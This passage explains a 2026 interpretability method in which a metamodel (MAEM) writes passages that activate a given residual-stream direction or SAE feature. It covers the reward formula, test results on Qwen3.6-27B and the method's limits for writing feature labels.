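Another approach avoids descriptions altogether. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a language model to write passages that activate a given direction. They call it a Maximally-Activating Example Metamodel (MAEM). It receives a direction $v$, such as the one that makes an SAE feature fire, and writes a passage $x$. The researchers then run the passage through the model under study and reward the closest match on any token:

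$$s(v,x) = \max_{t}\,\cos\big(v,\,h_t(x)\big)$$

where $h_t(x)$ is the model's activation on token $t$. The cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

For the contract-date feature, a MAEM might write "This Agreement is made on 3 March 2019 between the Supplier and the Customer." This sentence makes no claim about the feature that could be false. Anyone with access to the model can check whether the feature fires on the sentence with a single run and no judge. Examples could also help with concepts that nobody has a word for, because a text can show a concept without naming it.

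De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested a MAEM for Qwen3.6-27B on 512 SAE features that it hadn't trained on. A set of eight passages activated 89% of them, and for about 30% of the features, the best passage activated the feature more strongly than anything in 10 million tokens of ordinary text. The passages are also readable. Another model assigned them slightly higher probability than the natural text whose activations they imitated.

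In another test, the researchers built directions from 334 known concepts and had a judge read eight passages and choose the right concept from ten. The judge was right 96% of the time with MAEM passages, 93% with NLA texts (which were about four times as long), and 61% with the best matches from a search of ordinary text. People already have words for most of these concepts, so the result doesn't show how well examples work for unfamiliar ones.

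The passages are much less useful for writing labels. When an explainer wrote feature labels from them, a scorer using those labels accepted only 38% of new activating passages, compared with 71% for labels written from ordinary text. The scorer also rejected more of the non-activating passages, so the labels were specific but too narrow. This is probably because the reward favours the single best match and gives no credit for variety. If all eight passages for the contract-date feature were leases, a label based on them would be too narrow even though every example was valid.

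The MAEM also never activated 6.5% of the features, even with 64 attempts at each. Failures were common for features that depend on position, such as those for lists and tables, and very rare for features about topics. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that other systems that read a single direction will have trouble with the same features, because the direction alone may not determine the context in which the feature fires.

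A MAEM reduces the problem of meaning but does not remove it, because a reader still has to work out what the examples have in common. The reader in these tests was a language model, which might notice a pattern that people miss or group the passages by an association that only machines share. Researchers could test this by showing people the same eight passages and asking them to predict which new passages will activate the feature.
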